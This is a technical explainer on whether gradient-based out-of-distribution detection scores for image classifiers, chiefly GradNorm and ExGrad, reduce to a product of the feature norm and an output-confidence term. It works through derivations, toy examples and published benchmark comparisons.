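# Whether gradient-based out-of-distribution scores reduce to feature norms and output confidence

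## What are gradient-based out-of-distribution scores, and what is claimed for them?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained classifier is unlike its training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network for handwritten digits that receives a photograph of a cat. The network will still output a digit, and may well give it a high probability, since neural networks are often overconfident on such inputs. An alarm would be more useful than a confident label for a self-driving car in an unexpected emergency scene, or for a food-sorting line with a foreign, possibly allergenic object on it, two examples mentioned in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl,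 Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026).

Familiar inputs are called in-distribution (ID). In most of this literature, an OOD input is one that shows none of the classifier's classes. A blurred or snowy photograph of a known class is a different problem, because the classifier should still label it correctly.

Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are post hoc scores. They compute one number for each input from an already trained classifier and flag the input as OOD when the number falls below a threshold. Some scores are computed from the network's outputs or internal activations, while gradient-based scores are computed from gradients, the slopes that training uses to adjust the network's weights. One gradient-based score, GradNorm, performed strikingly well in 2021, but within a year researchers were disputing whether the gradient had contributed anything.

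### From an image to a score

Take one photograph and follow it through the network. Layer after layer turns the pixels into a list of activations, and the list that enters the last linear layer is the feature vector h. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W, which has one row of weights per class, and adds a constant for each class: z = Wh + b. The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives the probabilities p:

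p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a toy classifier has only the classes cat, dog and horse. A photograph of a cat might produce the logits (4, 1, 0), and so the probabilities 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A photograph of a teapot might produce (1.5, 1, 0.5), and so 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Three standard scores need nothing more than these numbers, and for all of them a higher value means "more likely ID":

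- MSP, the maximum softmax probability, is the largest entry of p: 0.94 for the cat, 0.51 for the teapot.
- MaxLogit is the largest entry of z: 4 for the cat, 1.5 for the teapot.
- Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentiated logits, log Σ_k exp(z_k): 4.07 for the cat, 2.18 for the teapot. (The original definition has a minus sign, which most later work drops.)

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, even though that level can be informative. Adding 10 to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities and MSP unchanged, but raises MaxLogit and energy by 10. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note that MSP and MaxLogit often perform alike on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but that MaxLogit can be substantially better on ImageNet, a collection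 of photographs in 1,000 classes.

To compare detectors, researchers run them on a mixture of ID and OOD images and report two figures. AUROC is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so random guessing gives 0.5. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that pass as ID when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, so lower is better.

FPR95 is the stricter of the two metrics, and it is still high on difficult images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Every combination of classifier and detector they tried had an FPR95 of at least 51%.

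### Gradients as a signal

A gradient requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from some target. The parameter gradient is the list of derivatives of that loss, one for each weight. If a weight's derivative is 3, a tiny increase in that weight raises the loss by three times as much. Training computes these derivatives by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output layer, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

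A norm summarizes the size of the list as a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, so (3, −4, 1) has L1 norm 8. The L2 norm, or ordinary length, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, about 5.1 for the same list.

We can also compute a gradient for a new image after training, without updating the weights. This requires a target, which during training is the image's label. Since a deployed classifier's inputs have no labels, the definition of a gradient score has to include some other target.

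Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, computed gradients using what they call a confounding label, which is unlike any label used in training. In their experiments it was a vector of ones, which marks the image as belonging to every class at once. The loss was binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They reasoned that a gradient reflects how much a network would need to change to represent an input properly. The network already has suitable features for a familiar image and would only need to attach them to the confounding label, whereas an unfamiliar image would also require new features and therefore a larger update.

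The method trains a small two-layer network to tell familiar from unfamiliar images, rather than thresholding the gradient's size directly. Its inputs are the squared L2 norms of the gradient for each set of parameters in an 18-layer network (the weights of one layer, the biases of another, and so on). With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and street-view house numbers as the OOD data, its reported AUROC was 0.998, against 0.883 for MSP, and it beat MSP on all six dataset pairs tested.

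The comparison is uneven, however, because the small network learned from gradients of both datasets, including examples from the same OOD set on which Lee and AlRegib then tested it, while MSP uses no OOD examples. Outside a benchmark, one seldom knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, removed the trained detector and kept a single norm. Computing their score, GradNorm, takes four steps.

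1. Run the image forward through the network to obtain h, z and p.
2. Measure how far p lies from the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the C classes the probability 1/C. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(u‖p) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k − log C. It is zero when p is itself uniform and grows as p concentrates on a few classes.
3. Differentiate this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights W. The result is a matrix with one entry for every pair of a feature and a class.
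4. Add up the absolute values of all the entries. The sum is the score, and a high value means ID.

The GradNorm score is S(x) = ‖∂KL(u‖p)/∂W‖₁. In the toy example, the divergence from step 2 is 1.30 for the cat and 0.08 for the teapot. Differentiating removes the constant log C and leaves the ordinary training gradient averaged over all C possible labels with equal weight, so GradNorm doesn't need to know the correct label.

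Huang and colleagues chose the details of GradNorm by experiment. They compared several norms, and L1 gave an FPR95 up to 22.31 percentage points lower than L2. Using the network's predicted class as the target instead of the uniform one worked far worse, and gradients from other parts of the network did not work as well as those from the last layer. GradNorm also outperformed the KL divergence of step 2 alone, which they took as a sign that gradients are more useful than outputs for detecting OOD inputs. The method needs no extra training, OOD examples or tuning. Its FPR95 was 15.45 percentage points lower than that of Lee and AlRegib's method, which they reproduced with random noise in place of the OOD examples.

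The main test used a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and four sets of out-of-distribution images whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures.

| FPR95 in %, lower is better | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 0.793 |
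| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 0.827 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 0.863 |

GradNorm's average FPR95 of 54.70 was 16.33 points below that of energy, the best rival score on average, and GradNorm led on three of the four sets. On Textures, the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, did better with 52.23, but it averaged 81.69 over the four sets. On a second architecture, DenseNet-121, GradNorm led energy by about ten points on average. On the main network, GradNorm still accepted more than half of the OOD images. In a series of related networks, it did worse on a ResNetv2-101 three times as wide as the standard version, with an FPR95 of 66.20 against 55.84.

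These results date from 2021. In January 2026, Krumpl and colleagues benchmarked 21 post hoc detectors on 56 differently trained ResNet-50 classifiers. GradNorm was among the weaker performers, while SCALE, which rescales the activations before computing energy, had the best average rank. GradNorm still beats energy on an ordinary ResNet-50. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured an average FPR95 over five OOD sets of 40.74 for GradNorm and 59.14 for energy, though SCALE did much better than both, at 24.76.

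### What the dispute is about

In the paper that introduced GradNorm, Huang and colleagues showed that the score equals the L1 norm of the feature vector h times a number computed from the output probabilities p alone. Nobody disputes this derivation. They saw the result as a strength because, on their account, GradNorm captures "joint information" from the feature space and the output space, and the product separates ID from OOD images better than either factor alone.

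Igoe and colleagues began from the same equation and concluded that the gradient is unnecessary, because a forward pass already gives both factors. One could just as well multiply the feature norm by a different output score, and on ImageNet at least one such product did better than GradNorm. They think GradNorm succeeds because it "fuses information about network encodings and outputted distributions". Their claim is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They allow that gradients may contain something useful, and say only that existing methods extract nothing from them that couldn't be obtained more easily in other ways.

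The two papers therefore disagree less about GradNorm itself than they appear to. The equality is exact, so the score can be computed without a backward pass, and "joint information" is a fair description of what the formula combines. The papers disagree about the larger claim that Huang and colleagues open with, that the gradient space is a separate source of information that earlier detectors had not used. A score that can be written entirely in terms of h and p is weak evidence for such a source.

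For GradNorm, the factorised form saves a modest amount of computation. Huang and colleagues already use only the last layer's gradients and call the added computation negligible. Still, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the gradient matrix has about two million entries, while the factorised form needs only one sum over 2,048 numbers and another over 1,000. The saving would be much larger for Lee and AlRegib's method, which backpropagates through every layer for every image, if a forward pass were enough.

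Lee and AlRegib expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients, while Huang and colleagues expected familiar images to do so. If the score is a feature norm times a measure of confidence, explaining why it works means explaining why a trained network gives familiar images longer feature vectors and more peaked outputs, which has little to do with gradients.

The answer also affects where researchers should look for better detectors. Huang and colleagues hoped their results would lead others to study the gradient space. Igoe and colleagues instead recommend combining more refined summaries of the hidden layers with scores of the output distribution. But the factorisation covers only the size of a last-layer gradient. It does not by itself settle what gradients from earlier layers might add, so their advice could be right about GradNorm but wrong about other gradient-based scores.

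## Why does the norm of a last-layer gradient split into two factors?

The split follows from how a linear layer works and has little to do with OOD detection or the KL divergence. Each weight in the last layer connects one feature to one class, so changing it changes only that class's logit, in proportion to the feature's value. Each derivative in the gradient is therefore one number for the class times one number for the feature, and the norm of the whole gradient is the norm of the class numbers times the norm of the feature numbers.

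### Deriving the product

Write the logit of class k as z_k = Σ_i W_ki h_i + b_k, and take any loss L that depends on the features and the last layer's weights only through the logits. Cross-entropy, energy and the KL divergence in GradNorm all qualify. Let g_k = ∂L/∂z_k be the loss's derivative in logit k. The weight W_ki occurs in z_k and in no other logit, and ∂z_k/∂W_ki = h_i, so the chain rule gives

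∂L/∂W_ki = g_k h_i

In matrix form the gradient is g hᵀ, an outer product. Its row for class k is the feature vector multiplied by g_k.

In the L1 norm, the double sum over classes and features comes apart:

Σ_k Σ_i |g_k h_i| = (Σ_k |g_k|) (Σ_i |h_i|) = ‖g‖₁ ‖h‖₁

Other entrywise norms split the same way. A norm of order q sums the q-th powers of the absolute entries and takes the q-th root, and since |g_k h_i|^q = |g_k|^q |h_i|^q, the result is ‖g‖_q ‖h‖_q. Changing the norm therefore changes both factors. When Huang and colleagues compared L1 with L2, they changed how both the features and the output were measured, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

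Including the biases barely changes the result. The derivative with respect to b_k is g_k, so including them is equivalent to appending a constant 1 to h. This raises ‖h‖₁ by 1, and the norm is still a product of two factors. GradNorm uses only the weights.

The result is older than its use in OOD detection. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) gave the L2 version as an efficient way to compute a separate gradient norm for every example in a training batch. The formula applies to every fully connected layer. Hidden layers need backpropagation to compute the derivative factor, but for the last layer this factor is usually a simple formula in p, so a last-layer score needs no backward pass.

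The formula also requires the layer to be applied only once per image. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per position. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) gives the L2 norm of such a sum. This norm depends on the inner products between activations, and between derivatives, at each pair of positions, so two overall lengths are not enough to compute it. A ResNet averages over positions before its last layer, so that layer receives a single h and the formula applies.

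### The two factors of GradNorm

It remains to find g for GradNorm's loss. Since log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), the divergence from the uniform distribution is

KL(u‖p) = −(1/C) Σ_k z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j) − log C

Differentiate in z_k. The first term gives −1/C, the second gives p_k and the constant gives nothing, so g_k = p_k − 1/C. The score is

S(x) = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_k |p_k − 1/C| = U · V

The feature term U is the L1 norm of h, and the output term V is the sum over classes. (Published versions of V differ by a constant. Huang and colleagues make it C times larger and divide by C outside, while Igoe and colleagues halve it and multiply by 2.)

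Igoe and colleagues also recognised that V is twice the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Here it is also the amount of probability one would have to move between classes to make p uniform. V ranges from 0, when every class has probability 1/C, to 2(1 − 1/C), when one class has probability 1.

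Some detectors divide the logits z by a temperature T before the softmax. This changes p and introduces a factor of 1/T in g. The factor is the same for every image, so it cannot change their ranking, but the change in p can.

### A worked example

Take three classes, no bias, h = (2, 0, 1) and p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Then g = (0.367, −0.133, −0.233), and the gradient matrix is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
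|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.733 | 0 | 0.367 |
| Class 2 | −0.267 | 0 | −0.133 |
| Class 3 | −0.467 | 0 | −0.233 |

The absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to 2.2. Multiplying U = 3 by V = 0.733 is quicker and gives the same number.

Now halve h. With no bias the logits halve too, and p flattens to about (0.523, 0.279, 0.198). U drops to 1.5 and V to 0.379, so the score is 0.57, roughly a quarter of what it was. The two factors are separate in the formula, but they aren't independent measurements, because p is computed from h. Rescaling the same feature vector further shows how the coupling changes:

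| h multiplied by | Largest probability | U | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.523 | 1.5 | 0.379 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 3 | 0.733 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.907 | 6 | 1.148 | 6.89 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 12 | 1.319 | 15.83 |

The first doubling nearly quadruples the score, because V nearly doubles along with U. In the last doubling, V is close to its upper limit of 1.333, so almost all of the increase comes from U.

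The coupling is limited because the feature norm can reflect changes in h that leave p the same. Suppose the second feature, which is 0 in the example, has the same weight for all three classes. Raising it from 0 to 3 adds an equal amount to every logit, so p doesn't change, but U doubles and the score rises to 4.4. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, h can move in at least 1,049 independent directions without changing p, because p depends on only 999 independent differences between logits. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a related approximate result for energy and MSP, showing that two images have nearly equal scores if they differ mainly along directions that barely affect the last layer's output.

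### What other losses give

Nothing above depended on the uniform target except the value of g. Other losses lead to other output terms, and some lead to none.

Start with cross-entropy to a label y, the loss −log p_y. Its derivative is p_k for every class other than y, and p_y − 1 for y itself. The absolute values sum to (1 − p_y) + (1 − p_y), so the L1 norm of the gradient is 2(1 − p_y)‖h‖₁. If y is the predicted class, this is 2(1 − p_max)‖h‖₁. ExGrad, which Igoe and colleagues proposed, averages the norm over labels drawn from the model's own p. Label k has weight p_k, so the average is

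ExGrad(x) = 2‖h‖₁ Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

Each term p_k(1 − p_k) is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p_k. The sum is small when the output is confident and large when it is not.

| Loss, and how the score uses it | Derivative g_k | L1 norm of the last-layer gradient | As p concentrates on one class, the output term |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from uniform (GradNorm) | p_k − 1/C | V‖h‖₁ | rises to 2(1 − 1/C) |
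| Cross-entropy to the predicted label | p_k, less 1 for that label | 2(1 − p_max)‖h‖₁ | falls to 0 |
| Cross-entropy, norms averaged over p (ExGrad) | p_k, less 1 for the drawn label | 2‖h‖₁ Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) | falls to 0 |
| Cross-entropy, norms averaged equally over all labels | p_k, less 1 for each label in turn | 2(1 − 1/C)‖h‖₁ | is constant |
| Energy, log Σ exp(z_k) | p_k | ‖h‖₁ | is constant |
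| MaxLogit | 1 for the top class, otherwise 0 | ‖h‖₁ | is constant |

Although energy and MaxLogit both respond to confidence, the bottom half of the table shows that the L1 norms of their last-layer gradients don't, because the entries of p sum to 1, as do those of a one-hot vector. For energy, this is true only in L1, since the output term in L2 is the length of p, which grows with confidence. The equal average over labels is one of the seven gradient scores that Igoe and colleagues tested on small image datasets. At the last layer it equals the feature norm times a constant, so its average AUROC of 0.850 there comes from the feature norm alone.

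The order of averaging and taking norms also matters. GradNorm averages the gradients over labels and then takes the norm, while ExGrad takes the norms first and then averages them. Averaging the gradients first with weights p gives zero for every image, because the average derivative in z_k is p_k − p_k. Igoe and colleagues included this score as well, using the squared L2 norm, and reported an average AUROC of 0.741 for its last-layer version. In exact arithmetic the AUROC would be 0.5, so the signal must come from how they carried out the computation, perhaps from rounding errors that grow with the entries.

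The last column of the table matters more for detection. If familiar images have both longer feature vectors and more confident outputs, the two factors of GradNorm move together, whereas those of ExGrad and the predicted-label score oppose each other. In the worked example, halving h reduces GradNorm from 2.2 to 0.57 but ExGrad only from 2.76 to 1.83, because its output term rises as the feature norm falls. This opposition is a likely reason why Huang and colleagues, using the predicted label as the target, found smaller gradients for ID images than for OOD images, the reverse of GradNorm, and heavy overlap between the two distributions.

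That reversed direction is the desired one in active learning, where the aim is to choose unlabelled examples that are worth paying someone to label. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, used the gradient for the predicted label two years before GradNorm and derived the same outer product. Their L2 formula for a label y is

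‖∂L/∂W‖₂² = (Σ_k p_k² + 1 − 2p_y) ‖h‖₂²

This is smallest when y is the predicted class, so the norm they computed is a lower bound on the norm for the true label. They noted that each row of the gradient is a rescaled copy of h, and considered this an advantage because the gradient then represents both the example and the uncertainty about it.

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, give a theoretical rationale for ExGrad. They consider how far small random changes to a network's weights would move its prediction, measured by KL divergence. ExGrad is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the average movement. They reason that if slight changes to the weights could easily alter a prediction, the network has not learned much about that input.

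The bound is loose for very small changes in the weights. To first order, the movement depends on the gradient averaged over p, which is zero, so the true movement shrinks with the square of the change, while the bound shrinks only in proportion to it. A tighter calculation still gives a product of two factors. For independent random changes of equal variance to the last layer's weights, the leading term of the average movement is a constant times ‖h‖₂² Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k), the squared feature norm times ExGrad's output term. The feature norm appears because a long feature vector amplifies any change in the weights that multiply it. This is a drawback for OOD detection, because a familiar image with a long feature vector counts as more uncertain, other things being equal.

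### Confident images

With many classes, V is nearly flat over much of the range that matters. Only classes with more than their even share 1/C add to the total variation distance, so V is twice the sum of the excesses p_k − 1/C over those classes. For 1,000 classes this gives:

| Output over 1,000 classes | Largest probability | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.9 | 1.798 |
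| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 1.978 |
| 0.999 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.999 | 1.996 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.5 | 1.996 |
| 0.1 on each of ten classes | 0.1 | 1.980 |

V grows by less than one percent when the largest probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999. A one percent increase in the feature norm outweighs this change, so the feature norm determines the ranking among confident images. The predicted-label score behaves differently because 1 − p_max falls tenfold over the same interval.

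The last two rows show that V only roughly measures the network's confidence in its answer. V is marginally higher when the network splits its probability equally among ten breeds of dog than when it gives one breed 0.99, because V measures how few of the thousand classes hold most of the probability, and ten is few. MSP would easily separate the two cases. For GradNorm, scoring them almost the same might be harmless or even useful, since an image that is certainly some kind of dog is probably ID for an ImageNet classifier.

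Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm at a temperature of T = 0.0625, which makes the logits entering the softmax 16 times their normal size. Nearly every output is then close to one-hot, and V is close to its maximum throughout. GradNorm's average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.7474 at this temperature, compared with 0.7465 for the feature norm alone and 0.863 for GradNorm at the normal temperature.

High temperatures also hurt performance, with an AUROC of 0.7675 at T = 1024. As T grows, V turns into a different statistic. For large T, p_k − 1/C is approximately (z_k − z̄)/(CT), where z̄ is the mean logit, so the score ranks images by the feature norm times the spread of the logits around their mean, which works less well on this benchmark. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result to V approaching zero, which makes ID and OOD images harder to distinguish, but that can't be the whole explanation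 because shrinking all the scores by a common factor leaves their order, and hence AUROC, unchanged.

### Three senses of "adds information"

Once training has fixed W and b, h determines z, z determines p, and p and h together determine the gradient for each loss in the table. The last-layer gradient is therefore a function of h, so its norm, its direction and anything else computed from it cannot contain information about the image that h lacks. For instance, *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the direction of a gradient and by default differentiates the largest logit. At the last layer, that gradient is a matrix with h in the predicted class's row and zeros elsewhere.

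By the data processing inequality, no computation on h can increase its mutual information with another variable, such as whether the image is ID or OOD. A last-layer gradient therefore adds no information about that variable to what the features already contain. The full gradient, with the biases included, also preserves the information in h, because it contains both g and g hᵀ, and dividing any row of g hᵀ by its nonzero g_k recovers h. Almost all of the loss comes from taking the norm, which reduces thousands of numbers to one.

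The baseline matters, though. Compared with the output probabilities alone, GradNorm does add something, since ‖h‖₁ is not a function of p.

Even with h as the baseline, the data processing inequality does not show that processing h cannot make OOD detection easier. The inequality also implies that h adds no information to the pixels, yet nobody concludes that OOD images should be detected by thresholding pixels. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection in general form by measuring information relative to a limited family of predictors, so that processing can create it. For example, decrypting a message creates no Shannon information, but it lets a reader who could not break the code predict things from the text.

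A post hoc detector with one threshold needs a formula to turn 2,048 activations into a single number, and GradNorm is such a formula. So a gradient score might add information in a second sense, as a convenient summary of what h already contains. The derivation also supports multiplying the two terms rather than adding them, with no coefficient to tune. But it does not determine which loss or norm to use, and the table of losses shows how much depends on that choice.

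The two norms may also miss useful information in h. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) divides h into a component along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder orthogonal to it. The remainder tends to point in a direction typical of the predicted class for ID images, but not for OOD images. On ImageNet, they estimate this direction from about 13 training images per class. A feature norm discards it. Yang and colleagues also object that GradNorm mixes features and logits into a "single indivisible score", so that nobody can correct the weaknesses of each part separately. The factorisation helps with this problem because it divides the score into two parts that one can inspect and replace.

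The third sense is practical and concerns whether a gradient score detects OOD images better than a strong forward-only score. Beating MSP or energy is not enough to show this, because neither has direct access to the feature norm. A fair baseline would also combine features and outputs, for example by multiplying ‖h‖₁ by energy. GradNorm in its factorised form is itself a forward-only score, so beating such baselines would be evidence for using this particular product, not for using backpropagation.

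Unlike the last-layer gradient, gradients from earlier layers depend on activations that h does not determine, since many different earlier activations can produce the same feature vector. These gradients could therefore add information to h even in the statistical sense, although the activations and weights of the whole network still determine them.

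## Do the two factors work as well without the gradient?

GradNorm's two factors work as well without the gradient, because their product, ‖h‖₁ times V, equals the score computed with a backward pass. Only experiments can show whether the score needs both factors and whether products not derived from a gradient detect OOD images just as well.

### Each factor alone on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues ran their ImageNet benchmark again with U alone and with V alone, on the same ResNetv2-101.

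| FPR95 in %, lower is better | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature term U | 77.84 | 61.90 | 76.42 | 67.84 | 71.00 | 0.747 |
| Output term V | 66.14 | 69.49 | 75.95 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 0.817 |
| Product (GradNorm) | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 0.863 |

The product beats the better factor on every OOD set, by 6 to 16 points. V is clearly stronger on iNaturalist, and U on SUN and Textures, so the two seem to miss different images. Combining scores tends to help in such cases. U alone matches the energy score's average FPR95 of 71.03, although it only sums 2,048 activations and ignores which class the network predicts.

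Average AUROC and average FPR95 rank U and V in opposite orders. AUROC compares every ID image with every OOD image, while FPR95 depends on a single threshold, set by the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images.

The same table helps to interpret another comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which GradNorm clearly outperformed the raw KL divergence. Differentiating the divergence both multiplies the score by the feature norm and replaces the divergence with V, a different measure of distance from the uniform distribution. The divergence equals energy minus the mean logit, less a constant. It averages the logarithms of all 1,000 probabilities, so it depends heavily on the hundreds of classes to which the network assigns almost no probability. V barely changes if the probability of such a class falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

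A fair test of the gradient would have compared GradNorm with the divergence multiplied by ‖h‖₁. Multiplying V by the feature norm U lowers the average FPR95 by 18 points, so the feature norm could well explain GradNorm's lead over the raw divergence too.

### Six pairings of small datasets

Igoe and colleagues took networks from a public library, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (street-view house numbers) or CIFAR-10. They used each dataset in turn as ID data and each of the others as OOD data, with 10,000 test images per dataset. They compared seven gradient scores, each computed with gradients from the last layer and from all layers, with the output terms of GradNorm and ExGrad, which involve no gradient.

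The two output terms had the highest mean AUROCs, 0.935 for GradNorm's V and 0.933 for ExGrad's output term. The best gradient score was ExGrad with 0.926 (0.925 from the last layer alone), and last-layer GradNorm had 0.906. MSP, the oldest of these scores, had 0.932, which is also higher than any gradient score.

One of the seven gradient scores is the feature norm times a constant, so the detailed results also contain an ablation of GradNorm:

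| AUROC, ID / OOD | U alone | V alone | GradNorm | ExGrad, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.974 | 0.896 | 0.963 |
| MNIST / SVHN | 0.939 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 / MNIST | 0.886 | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.995 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| SVHN / MNIST | 0.606 | 0.811 | 0.735 | 0.840 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.817 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
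| Mean | 0.850 | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.925 |

On these datasets, the product never beats the better factor. It ties with U when CIFAR-10 is the ID set and SVHN the OOD set, and otherwise falls between the two factors. Multiplying a good output score by the feature norm mostly makes it worse. The "joint information" that Huang and colleagues found on ImageNet is therefore not a general property of multiplying U by V.

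This is suggestive evidence at best. The standard deviations over the six pairings are 0.064 for V, 0.092 for last-layer GradNorm and 0.053 for the best ExGrad, much larger than the gaps between the means. But they mostly reflect differences in difficulty between pairings, so it is fairer to compare scores within each pairing. V beats each of GradNorm and last-layer ExGrad in five of the six. Two equally good scores would split six independent pairings at least that unevenly 22% of the time, and these pairings are not independent because they share only three networks.

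Two of the pairings are also odd tests of OOD detection. MNIST and SVHN both contain the digits 0 to 9, so a classifier trained on one should arguably label images from the other rather than reject them. The order is the same without these pairings, with means of 0.95 for V, 0.94 for the best ExGrad and 0.93 for GradNorm.

Output scores are not always better on small images, either. On CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet and four OOD sets, Huang and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 28.39 for GradNorm and 39.70 for energy. GradNorm did especially well on SVHN, as in the table above, but did worse than energy on Places.

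### Other products on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Igoe and colleagues used the same network, OOD sets and code base as Huang and colleagues. They computed four output scores with and without the factor ‖h‖₁. One of these scores, VarSum, is 1 − Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k), which subtracts ExGrad's output term from 1 so that higher values indicate ID inputs.

| AUROC | Small datasets, alone | Small datasets, times ‖h‖₁ | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times ‖h‖₁ |
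|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| V | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.816 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| VarSum | 0.933 | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.748 |

GradNorm is the product of V and the feature norm ‖h‖₁. Multiplying by the feature norm lowers the average of every output score on the small datasets, but on ImageNet it raises the average of every score except VarSum. The best product, ‖h‖₁ times energy, beats GradNorm on all four ImageNet OOD sets by 0.006 to 0.023. No last-layer gradient in the usual family produces this product, so a good product of encoding and output factors does not have to start from a gradient.

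Igoe and colleagues could not explain why VarSum is the exception. On every ImageNet OOD set, the AUROC of VarSum times ‖h‖₁ is within about 0.005 of what Huang and colleagues measured for the feature norm alone, as if VarSum were almost constant. A stray constant in the calculation would cause this. For instance, summing 1 − p_k(1 − p_k) over the 1,000 classes gives a number between 999 and 1,000, which can hardly change a ranking by feature norm. Whether or not this happened, the result is little evidence of how well VarSum's information combines with the feature norm.

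### Changing the norm of the features alone

Huang and colleagues applied each norm to the whole gradient, so their test changed the output term as well as the feature term. Suppose the network spreads its probability equally over ten of the 1,000 classes. With the L1 norm, the output term is 99% of its value for a network that is certain of one class. With L2 it is only 31%, and with an exponent of 0.3 it is 108%, so the less certain prediction gets the higher output term.

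The exponent has a different meaning for the features. A small exponent favours images that activate many features over images that activate a few strongly. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 0) have the same L1 norm, 3, but their L0.3 norms are 14.5 and 3. At the other extreme, the L∞ norm is the largest activation.

Igoe and colleagues separated the two effects by changing only the norm of h, trying 12 exponents with each of the four output scores. Multiplying the L0.3 norm by energy gave an average AUROC of 0.917 on ImageNet, up from 0.879 with the L1 norm. When Huang and colleagues switched the norm of the whole gradient from L1 to L0.3, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.836. A small exponent may suit the features but hurt GradNorm's output term. Comparing the two tests can't prove this, because they used different output scores.

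The figure of 0.917 is optimistic because the scan used the benchmark's test data, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. With so many images, chance errors in each AUROC are small. The greater risk is that 0.3 happens to suit this network and these four OOD sets. GradNorm has some of the same problem, since Huang and colleagues compared gradient norms on the same four sets they used for their main result. The best norm varied between sets. On Textures, the L0.8 norm had an FPR95 of 33.40, against 61.42 for L1, but on iNaturalist it was 16 points worse than L1.

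### What the ImageNet result supports

The comparison between ‖h‖₁ times energy and GradNorm uses only one trained network, so it shows that a forward-only product can outperform GradNorm, but not that this product generally does.

It also doesn't separate features from outputs as cleanly as the labels suggest. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) writes the largest logit as

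max_k (‖w_k‖₂ ‖h‖₂ cos(w_k, h) + b_k)

where w_k is the weight vector of class k. The L2 feature norm is therefore already a factor in MaxLogit, apart from the bias, and energy closely follows MaxLogit when one logit dominates. Energy's 0.827 on ImageNet is not the performance of outputs without the feature norm, and multiplying by ‖h‖₁ counts the norm roughly twice. Take the toy cat photograph with logits (4, 1, 0), assume there is no bias, and double its feature vector. Energy rises from 4.07 to 8.00, so ‖h‖₁ times energy nearly quadruples, while GradNorm grows only 2.2-fold because V is close to its limit. The better product may simply give more weight to the feature norm, or it may benefit from an output score that still distinguishes between confident images.

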